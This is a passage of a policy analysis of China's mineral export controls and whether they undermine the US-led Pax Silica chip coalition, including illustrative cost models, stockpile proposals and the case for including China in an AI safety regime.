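Teer and the policy analyst David Kemp draw very different conclusions from this record. Teer considers the controls a deliberate instrument. He quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi called on China to develop "assassin's mace" technologies, which give their owner a decisive advantage in a serious conflict. He thinks Beijing wants China to be self-sufficient enough to withstand a war over Taiwan while keeping foreign markets open to its exports. Mineral controls serve both aims because they weaken foreign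 defence industries and make governments hesitate to restrict Chinese goods.

He also sees intent in how China built the industry. He cites an estimate that state support for rare-earth production was $9 billion to $10 billion between 2010 and 2019. China stockpiled about 948 tons of gallium between 2005 and 2020, or 31% of total output, and it still directs producers to recover more gallium in its aluminium plan for 2025 to 2027.

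In *Assessing the Real China Critical-Minerals Threat*, written for the American policy group C3 Solutions, Kemp (2026) thinks the evidence for such a plan is thin. He attributes China's dominance mainly to comparative advantage, industrial policies with domestic aims, and rising environmental costs that drove Western producers out. As long as the supply stays open, Chinese citizens are subsidising foreign buyers. He writes that the controls have come "overwhelmingly in response" to restrictions by the United States and its allies. Using them forfeits the benefits the industry was built to deliver, which probably limits how far China will go.

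The two agree more about the sequence of events than their conclusions suggest, since Teer also says that Beijing first introduced the controls in response to American tariffs and technology restrictions. Their dispute about the industry's origins is harder to settle, because a gallium stockpile, for example, could be meant to drive down prices and ruin foreign competitors, or only to protect Chinese factories from a shortage. That dispute also matters less now, because the monopoly gives Beijing the same bargaining power whether or not anyone planned it.

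The more useful disagreement is about what would make China stop using its controls. If they are mainly reactions, as Kemp argues, they should ease when the provocation ends. The American cases in the table partly fit this. Beijing suspended its October 2025 package when Washington suspended the affiliates rule, but it kept the April 2025 licensing after the tariffs fell and used it to limit how much foreign companies could buy. The Japanese case fits worst, because Japan had made a statement about Taiwan but imposed no new trade restriction. It is a large exception, even though Kemp's "overwhelmingly" allows for some.

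Teer's reading also has a problem. If the deterrent worked as well as he describes, it should have prevented the November 2026 chip rule, or China should at least have responded to it quickly. The record so far fits a narrower claim than either author's, which is that China usually begins by responding to someone else's move, then keeps whatever parts of the response prove useful.

### Beijing's own account

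Chinese officials describe the controls as lawful regulation that is open to all compliant civilian buyers. Cui, who also sits on advisory bodies of the commerce ministry, makes this argument most fully. He calls the October 2025 package a reciprocal response because, by his count, Washington had introduced around 20 restrictive measures since the Madrid talks that September. He adds that China copied its 50% rule from an American one issued ten days earlier, and that American law has applied to foreign-made goods since 1959. In his view, China's system is more restrained than America's and "non-discriminatory in principle".

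The comparison with American law is largely fair, and Chinese officials see their control over processed rare earths much as Washington sees its control over Nvidia's best chips. China's claim that its controls do not discriminate between countries is true of only some rules. The April 2025 licensing rules apply to every country, but the December 2024 ban was specific to the United States, and the January 2026 measures were specific to Japan. Even when a rule applies to all countries, MOFCOM decides each application separately and publishes no reasons, so a buyer cannot show that it was discriminated against.

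### What the controls cost China

The immediate cost to China is very small. It shipped 869 tons less yttrium oxide to Japan in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier. At the Chinese price in November 2026, that shortfall was worth about $8 million. Beijing can afford to lose that much indefinitely, so Kemp's argument about cost must depend on other losses.

China's controls have provoked retaliation from the United States. In response to slow rare-earth licensing in May 2025, the United States cut off China's access to chip-design software for more than a month and withheld parts for its aircraft programme. It responded to the October package of controls by threatening a 100% tariff. In both cases, China needed a deal partly to undo the retaliation.

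The other loss, of foreign customers, is slower. Each interruption helps foreign governments justify a price floor or a new refinery, and a customer that has paid for a second supplier may never fully return. Teer also accepts this. He thinks Beijing let exports recover in late 2025 because cutting them to zero would have set off an all-out effort to replace China. If he is right, Beijing will prefer to keep foreign buyers short of material without cutting them off, which is roughly what it did with yttrium and dysprosium in 2026.

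## Do China's chokepoints make a compute club that excludes it unstable?

China's chokepoints weaken a compute club that excludes it, but they have not broken one up so far. Japan and the Netherlands have kept their restrictions on chipmaking machines through more than three years of Chinese mineral controls. The United States is more likely to weaken the club, because it negotiates with Beijing on its own and has already suspended some of its restrictions. Pax Silica, the wider US-led coalition, has grown quickly, but its members have promised so little that none has had to make a sacrifice to belong.

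### Four ways a club can fail

People who call a compute club unstable may have any of four failures in mind:

1. The club never forms, because governments that fear losing Chinese materials decline to join or agree only to rules that don't bother Beijing.
2. A member leaves. It can do so openly, or it can stay in name and enforce the rules loosely.
3. The leader trades the rules away. Washington relaxes a restriction in a deal with Beijing, and the other members find out afterwards.
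4. China stops needing the club, because its own companies learn to make what the members withhold.

The right remedy depends on what threatens the club. For example, a shared mineral stockpile can keep a member that fears a supply cutoff from leaving, but it does little to stop an American president from making a deal with China and nothing to slow China's engineers.

### Why power rises so steeply near a monopoly

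The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman named the general problem in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks such as bank messaging and the internet tend to run through a few hubs because it is cheaper for everyone to use the same ones. A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). Most of their examples are American, but China's refineries fit the pattern. Licence applications show MOFCOM which foreign factories need which materials, and MOFCOM can cut a factory off by refusing a licence. Farrell and Newman add that a state needs suitable laws and agencies to use a hub like this. China relied on unwritten orders in 2010 and has put such laws in place since 2020.

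How much power a hub gives is the subject of *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024), by the economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger. In their model, a country can demand no more than its target would lose by refusing, and that loss grows disproportionately as the country's share of supply nears 100%. A standard formula shows why:

cost of the input after a cut-off ÷ cost before = (1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1))

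Here s is the share of supply that disappears, and σ measures how easily buyers can replace one supplier's product with another's. With σ set at 3, an invented value, the results are:

| Share of supply cut off | Example | Cost afterwards, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | | 1.4 |
| 74% | Refined germanium from China | 2.0 |
| 91% | Refined magnet rare earths from China | 3.3 |
| 99% | Gallium from China | 10 |

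The table illustrates the shape of the curve and does not predict prices. The formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can expand immediately without charging more, so its results are too optimistic for the first months.

The same steepness helps the club. Cutting China's share of a material from 99% to 90% would lower the multiple from 10 to about 3, whereas a cut from 50% to 41% would hardly change it. Clayton and colleagues conclude that countries can gain a lot of security by diversifying a few key inputs, without breaking up much of world trade. But they also find that countries diversifying separately break up trade more than is good for them as a group, which is a reason to coordinate.

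### When is it worth staying?

A member that considers only its own costs will stay if:

gains from membership ≥ (probability of a Chinese cut-off × its cost) − compensation from partners

The probability of a cutoff should include only the risk that club membership adds. Beijing cut off Japan over a remark about Taiwan, which a Japanese prime minister could have made even if Japan belonged to no club. The gains from membership include access to chips and avoiding whatever penalties Washington would impose on a country that left.

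Suppose, using invented numbers, that two members each gain $5 billion a year from the club, and each faces a 20% chance every year that China cuts off its mineral supplies because of its membership. One has large car and machinery industries and would lose $40 billion in a cut-off. The other is less exposed and would lose $10 billion. The club then builds a stockpile, mostly in the more exposed country, and the less exposed country pays for it.

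| Billions of dollars a year | Exposed member | Sheltered member |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from membership | 5 | 5 |
| Expected cost of a cut-off, no stockpile | 20% × 40 = 8 | 20% × 10 = 2 |
| **Net result without a stockpile** | **−3, leaves** | **+3, stays** |
| Expected cost with a stockpile | 20% × 20 = 4 | 20% × 8 = 1.6 |
| Payment for the stockpile | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Net result with a stockpile** | **+1, stays** | **+2.8, stays** |

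The partners could also keep the exposed member in the club by paying it $3 billion a year in cash, but the stockpile achieves the same result for a fifth of that amount. The sheltered member ends up $0.2 billion a year worse off than before, so it should agree if losing its partner would cost it more than that.

Dividing the gain by the cost gives the probability of a cut-off at which the exposed member would leave, which is 12.5% without the stockpile and 25% with it. Nobody can estimate the real probability precisely enough to distinguish 12.5% from 25%, so two ministers with the same intelligence reports could reasonably disagree about staying. The stockpile might also make a cut-off less likely, because Beijing gains less from one that hurts less. But it would help only for a limited time, and Japan's yttrium shortage has already lasted about a year.

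### What a cut-off costs China

Beijing has its own sum to do. A cut-off is worth it if:

chance that the target gives in × value of the concession > lost sales + cost of retaliation + lost future leverage

Say the concession is worth $20 billion to China and the chance of getting it is 30%, so the expected gain is $6 billion. Lost sales are $0.1 billion, retaliation by the target costs $3 billion, and the new refineries that foreigners build in response cost another $2 billion in lost leverage. The total cost is $5.1 billion, so Beijing goes ahead. If the target's partners joined in and doubled the retaliation, the cost would be $8.1 billion and Beijing would be better off holding back. (These numbers are invented too, apart from the tiny role of lost sales, which matches the record.)

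Threatening a cut-off hurts China less than imposing one, since China loses little if the target gives in, but the threat has to be believable. After China's partial cut-off of Japan, threats of other partial cut-offs are believable. A threat to halt exports to every country over an ordinary trade dispute is less so. Teer says an approaching war over Taiwan is one situation in which Beijing might impose a total halt, especially if Europe joined in sanctions.

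China also buys huge numbers of foreign chips. If a memory factory in South Korea stopped for lack of yttrium, Chinese phone makers would be among the customers short of chips. That gives Beijing a reason to keep foreign chip factories supplied, but that reason weakens as the club cuts off more Chinese buyers. This is a drawback of a very strict club, although China would still need many ordinary chips from the same companies.

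### The machine controls as a club

The closest thing to a working compute club is the alignment of American, Dutch and Japanese export controls on chipmaking machines. The United States restricted exports in October 2022 and reached an unpublished understanding with the other two governments in January 2023. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of equipment that July. In September the Dutch government did the same for ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines, which are a generation older than its extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines.

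China announced its gallium and germanium licensing three days after the Dutch published their rule. Neither the Netherlands nor Japan backed down, and in September 2024 the Dutch government extended its licensing to two older ASML models. The same month, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had threatened severe retaliation if Japan further tightened its controls on chipmaking machines. Toyota had reportedly told the Japanese government that it feared losing access to critical minerals. In 2026 Japan lost much of its supply of some of these minerals in a dispute over Taiwan, but it kept its controls on the machines.

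In 2025 China also directly demanded that the EU drop policies including its export controls on dual-use goods in return for relief on rare earths, according to *Beijing Hold'em*, a paper for the European Council on Foreign Relations (Gehrke and Schmelzer, 2026). The Dutch machine controls stayed in place after this demand too.

The alignment is not entirely voluntary, so it is weaker evidence of loyalty. Washington can restrict many of the same machines through its foreign direct product rule. In December 2024 it exempted Japan and the Netherlands from a new version of that rule because they had comparable controls of their own. A government that dropped its controls would risk losing both the exemption and the right to decide for itself. In Farrell and Newman's terms, ASML depends on two hubs, China for magnets and the United States for parts and technology. Either can withhold its supplies,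 but so far the American threat has mattered more.

Members have resisted new rules much more than they have abandoned old ones. In June 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington. That same week the Dutch were lobbying there against a bill that would let the United States block some of ASML's sales to China (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). The Dutch can easily point out that Washington wants ASML to give up more Chinese customers but agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips in China.

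Something similar happened during the Cold War. The Western allies coordinated their controls on exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, which had no treaty but lasted from 1949 to 1994. In 1982 Washington tried to stop European companies from supplying a pipeline that would bring Soviet gas to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to honour their contracts, and Washington lifted the measures within months. The allies stayed in the committee after refusing a rule that affected their own energy supply.

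### Pax Silica's members and promises

Pax Silica began in December 2025 with a one-page declaration, which NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* prints in full. Its signatories "encourage efforts to partner" on everything from minerals to AI models. They call it important to coordinate how they protect sensitive technologies, and they intend to act together against unfair trade practices "as appropriate". The declaration doesn't list controlled goods, require members to hold stocks, or promise help to a member that loses its Chinese supply. It refers to "countries or entities of concern" without naming China.

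Seven countries signed the Pax Silica declaration at the start: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories, according to a timeline by ITIF, an American technology-policy think tank (*Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, 2026). Later signatories include India, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands, which had attended the first summit without signing. The European Commission signed for the EU as a whole on 25 June (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Taiwan attended the founding summit as a guest.

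The biggest group joined around a summit in Washington that week. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) counts nine new parties, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) counts ten. The coalition now has three main documents:

| Document | Signatories | Content |
|---|---|---|
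| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 25 by August 2026 | Shared aims for AI supply chains |
| AI Opportunity Statement, June 2026 | 35 | Wider access to AI, and growth rather than strict regulation |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 | Common definitions of what to protect, and five working groups |

The San Francisco Declaration is the most specific. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that it defines sensitive technologies to include materials, components and production know-how as well as software. The State Department called it "a working partnership with a common baseline" in a press release quoted in The Hitavada's *India, 9 nations sign deal for super intelligence supply chains* (2026). But Radar Digital notes that the declaration creates no tariffs, trade bans or treaty-like obligations, and that any real measure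 depends on later decisions.

All seven founders signed the coalition's most detailed agreement, along with India, Qatar and the UAE. The Netherlands and Taiwan, home to ASML and TSMC, did not. Taiwan's diplomatic status keeps it out of many agreements, and the Netherlands had joined Pax Silica only five months earlier, so their absence need not reflect fear of losing Chinese minerals.

US funding is small and uncertain. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. Even the full amount is a tenth of what the IEA thinks a one-year stockpile of magnets and magnet rare earths would cost. The department has also proposed up to $50 million for a system that would compare cargo manifests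 with customs and shipping records, starting in Panama. That could help catch smuggled chips, but it wouldn't replace any Chinese material.

The coalition's rapid growth is poor evidence that it is stable, because membership requires so little that no member needs to leave.

### Washington's demand to pick a side

In August 2026 the State Department was preparing to tell partners that it would exclude them from its coalition if they also joined China's, according to Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026). *US tells 35 countries to pick a side on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the draft letter was addressed to all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. According to the Israeli news site ynet, the draft described signing the Pax Silica declaration as a commitment and not just a subscription to a club.

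Kazakhstan was the only country known to belong to both camps. Washington wanted it for its minerals, and it had also joined the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Xi Jinping launched in July. ChinaTechNews's *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026) summarises Beijing's reply, which was that forcing countries to choose would hold back global progress and benefit nobody. Chinese state media also criticised the November declaration on these grounds. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls the ten signatories an "exclusive small circle".

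Under an ultimatum, a country that stays in the club loses everything it would have got from the Chinese organisation, so the condition for staying must subtract that loss from the benefits of membership. Beijing has increased the loss by offering the organisation's members help with Chinese AI exports. For Kazakhstan, which trades heavily with neighbouring China, the net benefit of staying could easily be negative.

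Whether the ultimatum makes sense depends on what Pax Silica is for. If members are going to share controlled chips or information about smuggling, a country that also belongs to a rival group is a risk. If the aim is to find metal outside China, driving away a country with ore weakens the club. Kazakhstan could sell gallium to Japan whichever AI organisations it joined.

### The argument that dependence erodes the club

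China can put pressure on one member at a time. When it cut off Japan in January 2026, Pax Silica did not oblige the other members to respond. Each had a reason to keep quiet, since MOFCOM was still deciding their licence applications. A competitor in another member country might have won customers from a Japanese company that could no longer deliver.

Teer also expects shortages to cause disputes between the EU and its partners, because American and Japanese stockpiles and new refineries mostly serve American and Japanese companies. Even in a club created to share supply, the richest members could outbid the rest for the same dysprosium.

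The costs of restricting exports are just as uneven. Gehrke and Schmelzer point out that they fall on a few places and are hard to share across a bloc. If the Netherlands stops servicing ASML's machines in China, one Dutch region bears most of the lost income, while everyone gets the security benefit.

On this view, the club's most serious problem is its leader, the United States. Washington and Beijing negotiated the October 2025 truce by themselves. Europe benefited from the suspension of rare-earth controls, but it had no part in writing the deal and has none in extending it, so Gehrke and Schmelzer ask what happens if the next version leaves Europe out. Japan has already had this experience, since its shortages continued after the truce (Seth, 2026, *Can the US and its allies break China's grip on rare earths*). An ally that sees Washington bargaining for itself may make its own deal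 with Beijing before the Americans make a better one. *The Dawn of a New Cold War* (Feffer, 2026) describes "constructive strategic stability", the goal Trump and Xi set in May 2026, as an attempt at a "G2", in which the two largest powers settle matters between themselves.

Gehrke and Schmelzer also raise the possibility that China has the upper hand in any escalation, at least for now, because Western armed forces depend on its rare earths. They aren't sure this is true, but if Chinese leaders believe it, they will be quicker to use their controls.

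### The argument that it leaves a narrower club standing

The opposing argument starts from the mutual dependence of the United States and China. Gehrke and Schmelzer conclude that 2025 showed that each has leverage over the other's critical sectors. Each serious escalation that year ended in a deal within weeks or months. Beijing extended its own suspensions five days after Washington tightened its chip rules again in November 2026.

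Pressure from China also leads countries to join the coalition. Jacob Helberg, the American official who designed Pax Silica, told Seth that China's mineral controls had put allies "on alert". He has an interest in saying so, but the timing supports him, since the coalition grew from seven signatories to 25 in eight months of continuing shortages. It grew partly because membership requires little, but that doesn't explain why governments wanted a forum on mineral supply.

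The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea could maintain most of the important chip restrictions by themselves, so a club that withholds chips does not need 25 members. Japan, Taiwan and South Korea also rely unusually heavily on the United States for their defence. If Kazakhstan or Qatar left, China would still be unable to buy an EUV machine. On this argument, the chokepoints limit how far the club can go. Members keep their existing rules on the most advanced machines and chips, refuse new rules on older machines that earn a lot of money, and leave mid-range chips open to bargaining.

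So far, the allies' behavior fits the second argument better, while that of the United States, the club's leader, better fits the first. No ally has dropped an export control on chipmaking machines to get minerals, but Washington has suspended the affiliates rule. The Dutch retreat over Nexperia is a partial exception among the allies, though it did not involve machine controls or minerals.

This record is limited evidence for two reasons. First, it includes only partial cut-offs, and Japanese chipmakers have got through theirs with stocks and other suppliers. No government has yet had to choose between keeping its machine controls and obtaining a material that its chip factories had run out of. Second, quiet defection is hard to detect, because a government could approve a few more doubtful licences or investigate smuggling less keenly without changing its rules.

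### Joint retaliation and shared stocks

Going by the sums above, a club would be stronger if a cut-off did more harm to China or less harm to the target. Finding other suppliers reduces the harm to the target, but Gehrke and Schmelzer give three reasons why it isn't enough on its own. First, it takes years, whereas a cut-off takes days. Second, other powers work against it, since Beijing wants Europe to depend on Chinese industry and Washington wants Europe to depend on American technology. Third, governments often don't know where the next chokepoint is, as happened with Nexperia's Chinese plants.

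They therefore want Europe to be able to punish coercion. Teer goes further and proposes that Europe, Japan and the United States align their retaliation, mainly by threatening to withhold chip technology. If Beijing expected to lose access to Dutch machine parts and American software as well as Japanese chemicals, it would think harder before cutting off Japan.

Europe would struggle to keep that promise under its ordinary rules. Each EU country decides its own dual-use export controls, and EU sanctions need unanimity. The anti-coercion instrument, an EU law that allows countermeasures against economic pressure, is a way around both. Gehrke and Schmelzer write that the EU could use it to add temporary export restrictions through licences or quotas. But China could eventually replace most of Europe's technologies or buy them elsewhere, so Europe would usually need Japan and the United States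 to act at the same time.

Joint retaliation turns a dispute between China and one member into a dispute with all of them. Beijing might then restrict exports to every member, and those uninvolved in the original dispute would lose supply. Promises to retaliate are also hard to believe because keeping them would hurt the members that made them. South Korea, for example, may sincerely promise to retaliate on Japan's behalf but later face pressure from its own battery makers not to.

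Stocks are easier to promise because members pay for them in advance. The IEA, which oil-importing countries founded in 1974 after the Arab oil embargo, is a good precedent. Members must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net oil imports, and the founding treaty set out how to share oil when supply fell by 7% or more. A minerals club could copy both rules. It would need to agree on shares before a shortage, because a government with the only yttrium in the club will be reluctant to hand it over while its own factories are short. Storing each member's share on its own territory would avoid some of these disputes.

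Neither measure addresses the conduct of the United States as the club's leader. To influence that, the other members would need a say in American decisions, such as a rule requiring Washington to consult them before relaxing a control they also enforce. The published Pax Silica texts contain no such provision, and it is hard to imagine the present administration accepting one.

### Denial, supply and safety

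The three purposes of a club lead to different answers about its stability.

A club that **denies chips to China** can manage with very few members, but it gives Beijing the strongest reason to retaliate. It also has a limited life, because denial guarantees Chinese companies a home market for their own chips and machines, which brings forward the day when China no longer needs the members' products. Chinese industry would catch up sooner still if Beijing could trade minerals such as yttrium for a few more years of advanced chips or machine parts. The club is therefore most at risk from its leader making such deals in the short run and from Chinese engineering in the long run.

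A **supply club** exists because of the chokepoints, and Chinese pressure holds it together. The main danger to it is a long period in which China relaxes that pressure. Suppose MOFCOM approved every application for two years and the price of dysprosium outside China fell back to the Chinese price. Manufacturers would return to the cheaper source, parliaments would question the price floors, and members would stop paying for stocks they never used. Molycorp's bankruptcy after the last crisis shows how this can end.

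A **safety club** exists to make sure that nobody builds dangerous AI with its chips. It fails if a large country outside it trains such systems anyway, which is a bigger problem for it than minerals. The more the members slow themselves down, the more an outsider can catch up, and the harder it becomes for members to keep to their own rules. Pax Silica is not a safety club. MLex describes its AI statement as a commitment to growth over strict regulation, and IANS's *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026) quotes Helberg as saying "there's no ceiling to technology".

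### What including China would require

The argument for admitting China to a safety club is that rules that leave it out will apply to a shrinking share of the risk. China makes some of its own AI chips, trains models close to the frontier, and will probably depend less on foreign hardware each year. Membership would also remove Beijing's main reason to use minerals against the club. On 10 November 2026, the signatories of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch government, accepted that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone.

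In practice, at least the following would have to change:

- Inspectors would need access to large data centres in both China and the United States. Beijing would have to give permanent consent to foreign inspections, which its export-control rules otherwise restrict. American companies would have to open their doors too, and might find it just as unwelcome.
- The club would have to count chips made in China. It can track what Nvidia and TSMC sell, but a Huawei processor made in Shanghai never passes through a member's hands.
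- Washington would have to let China buy advanced chips, which reverses the policy it has followed since 2022. Without them, Beijing would be accepting limits in exchange for nothing.
- There would need to be a plan for withdrawal. China would keep any chips it already had, so the club could deliver them in instalments. If it had agreed to sell 400,000 chips in a year and delivered 100,000 each quarter, a withdrawal after six months would leave China with 200,000. (The figures are invented.) Members would probably continue to withhold chipmaking machines to guard against the same risk.

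Mutual dependence might even be useful. If mineral licences and chip deliveries followed the same quarterly schedule, each side would have something to lose by breaking the rules. But the two governments often quarrel about other things, and a dispute over soybeans could hold up a shipment of gallium, then a shipment of chips, and finally the inspections.

Opponents of admitting China argue that an American lead is itself a safety measure. If the United States and its allies are well ahead, they can slow down and test their systems without needing anyone else's agreement, whereas selling China chips would use up that lead in return for promises China might break. This argument depends on how long the lead would last if China were denied chips and whether inspectors could detect a large hidden data centre, both of which are disputed. Including China looks much better if the lead is short and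 inspection works, and excluding it looks much better otherwise.

The two governments have made only small moves towards such a bargain, including an agreement in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI risks. Two months later, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin issued a four-point statement in Shenzhen, in which they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI, chips or minerals.
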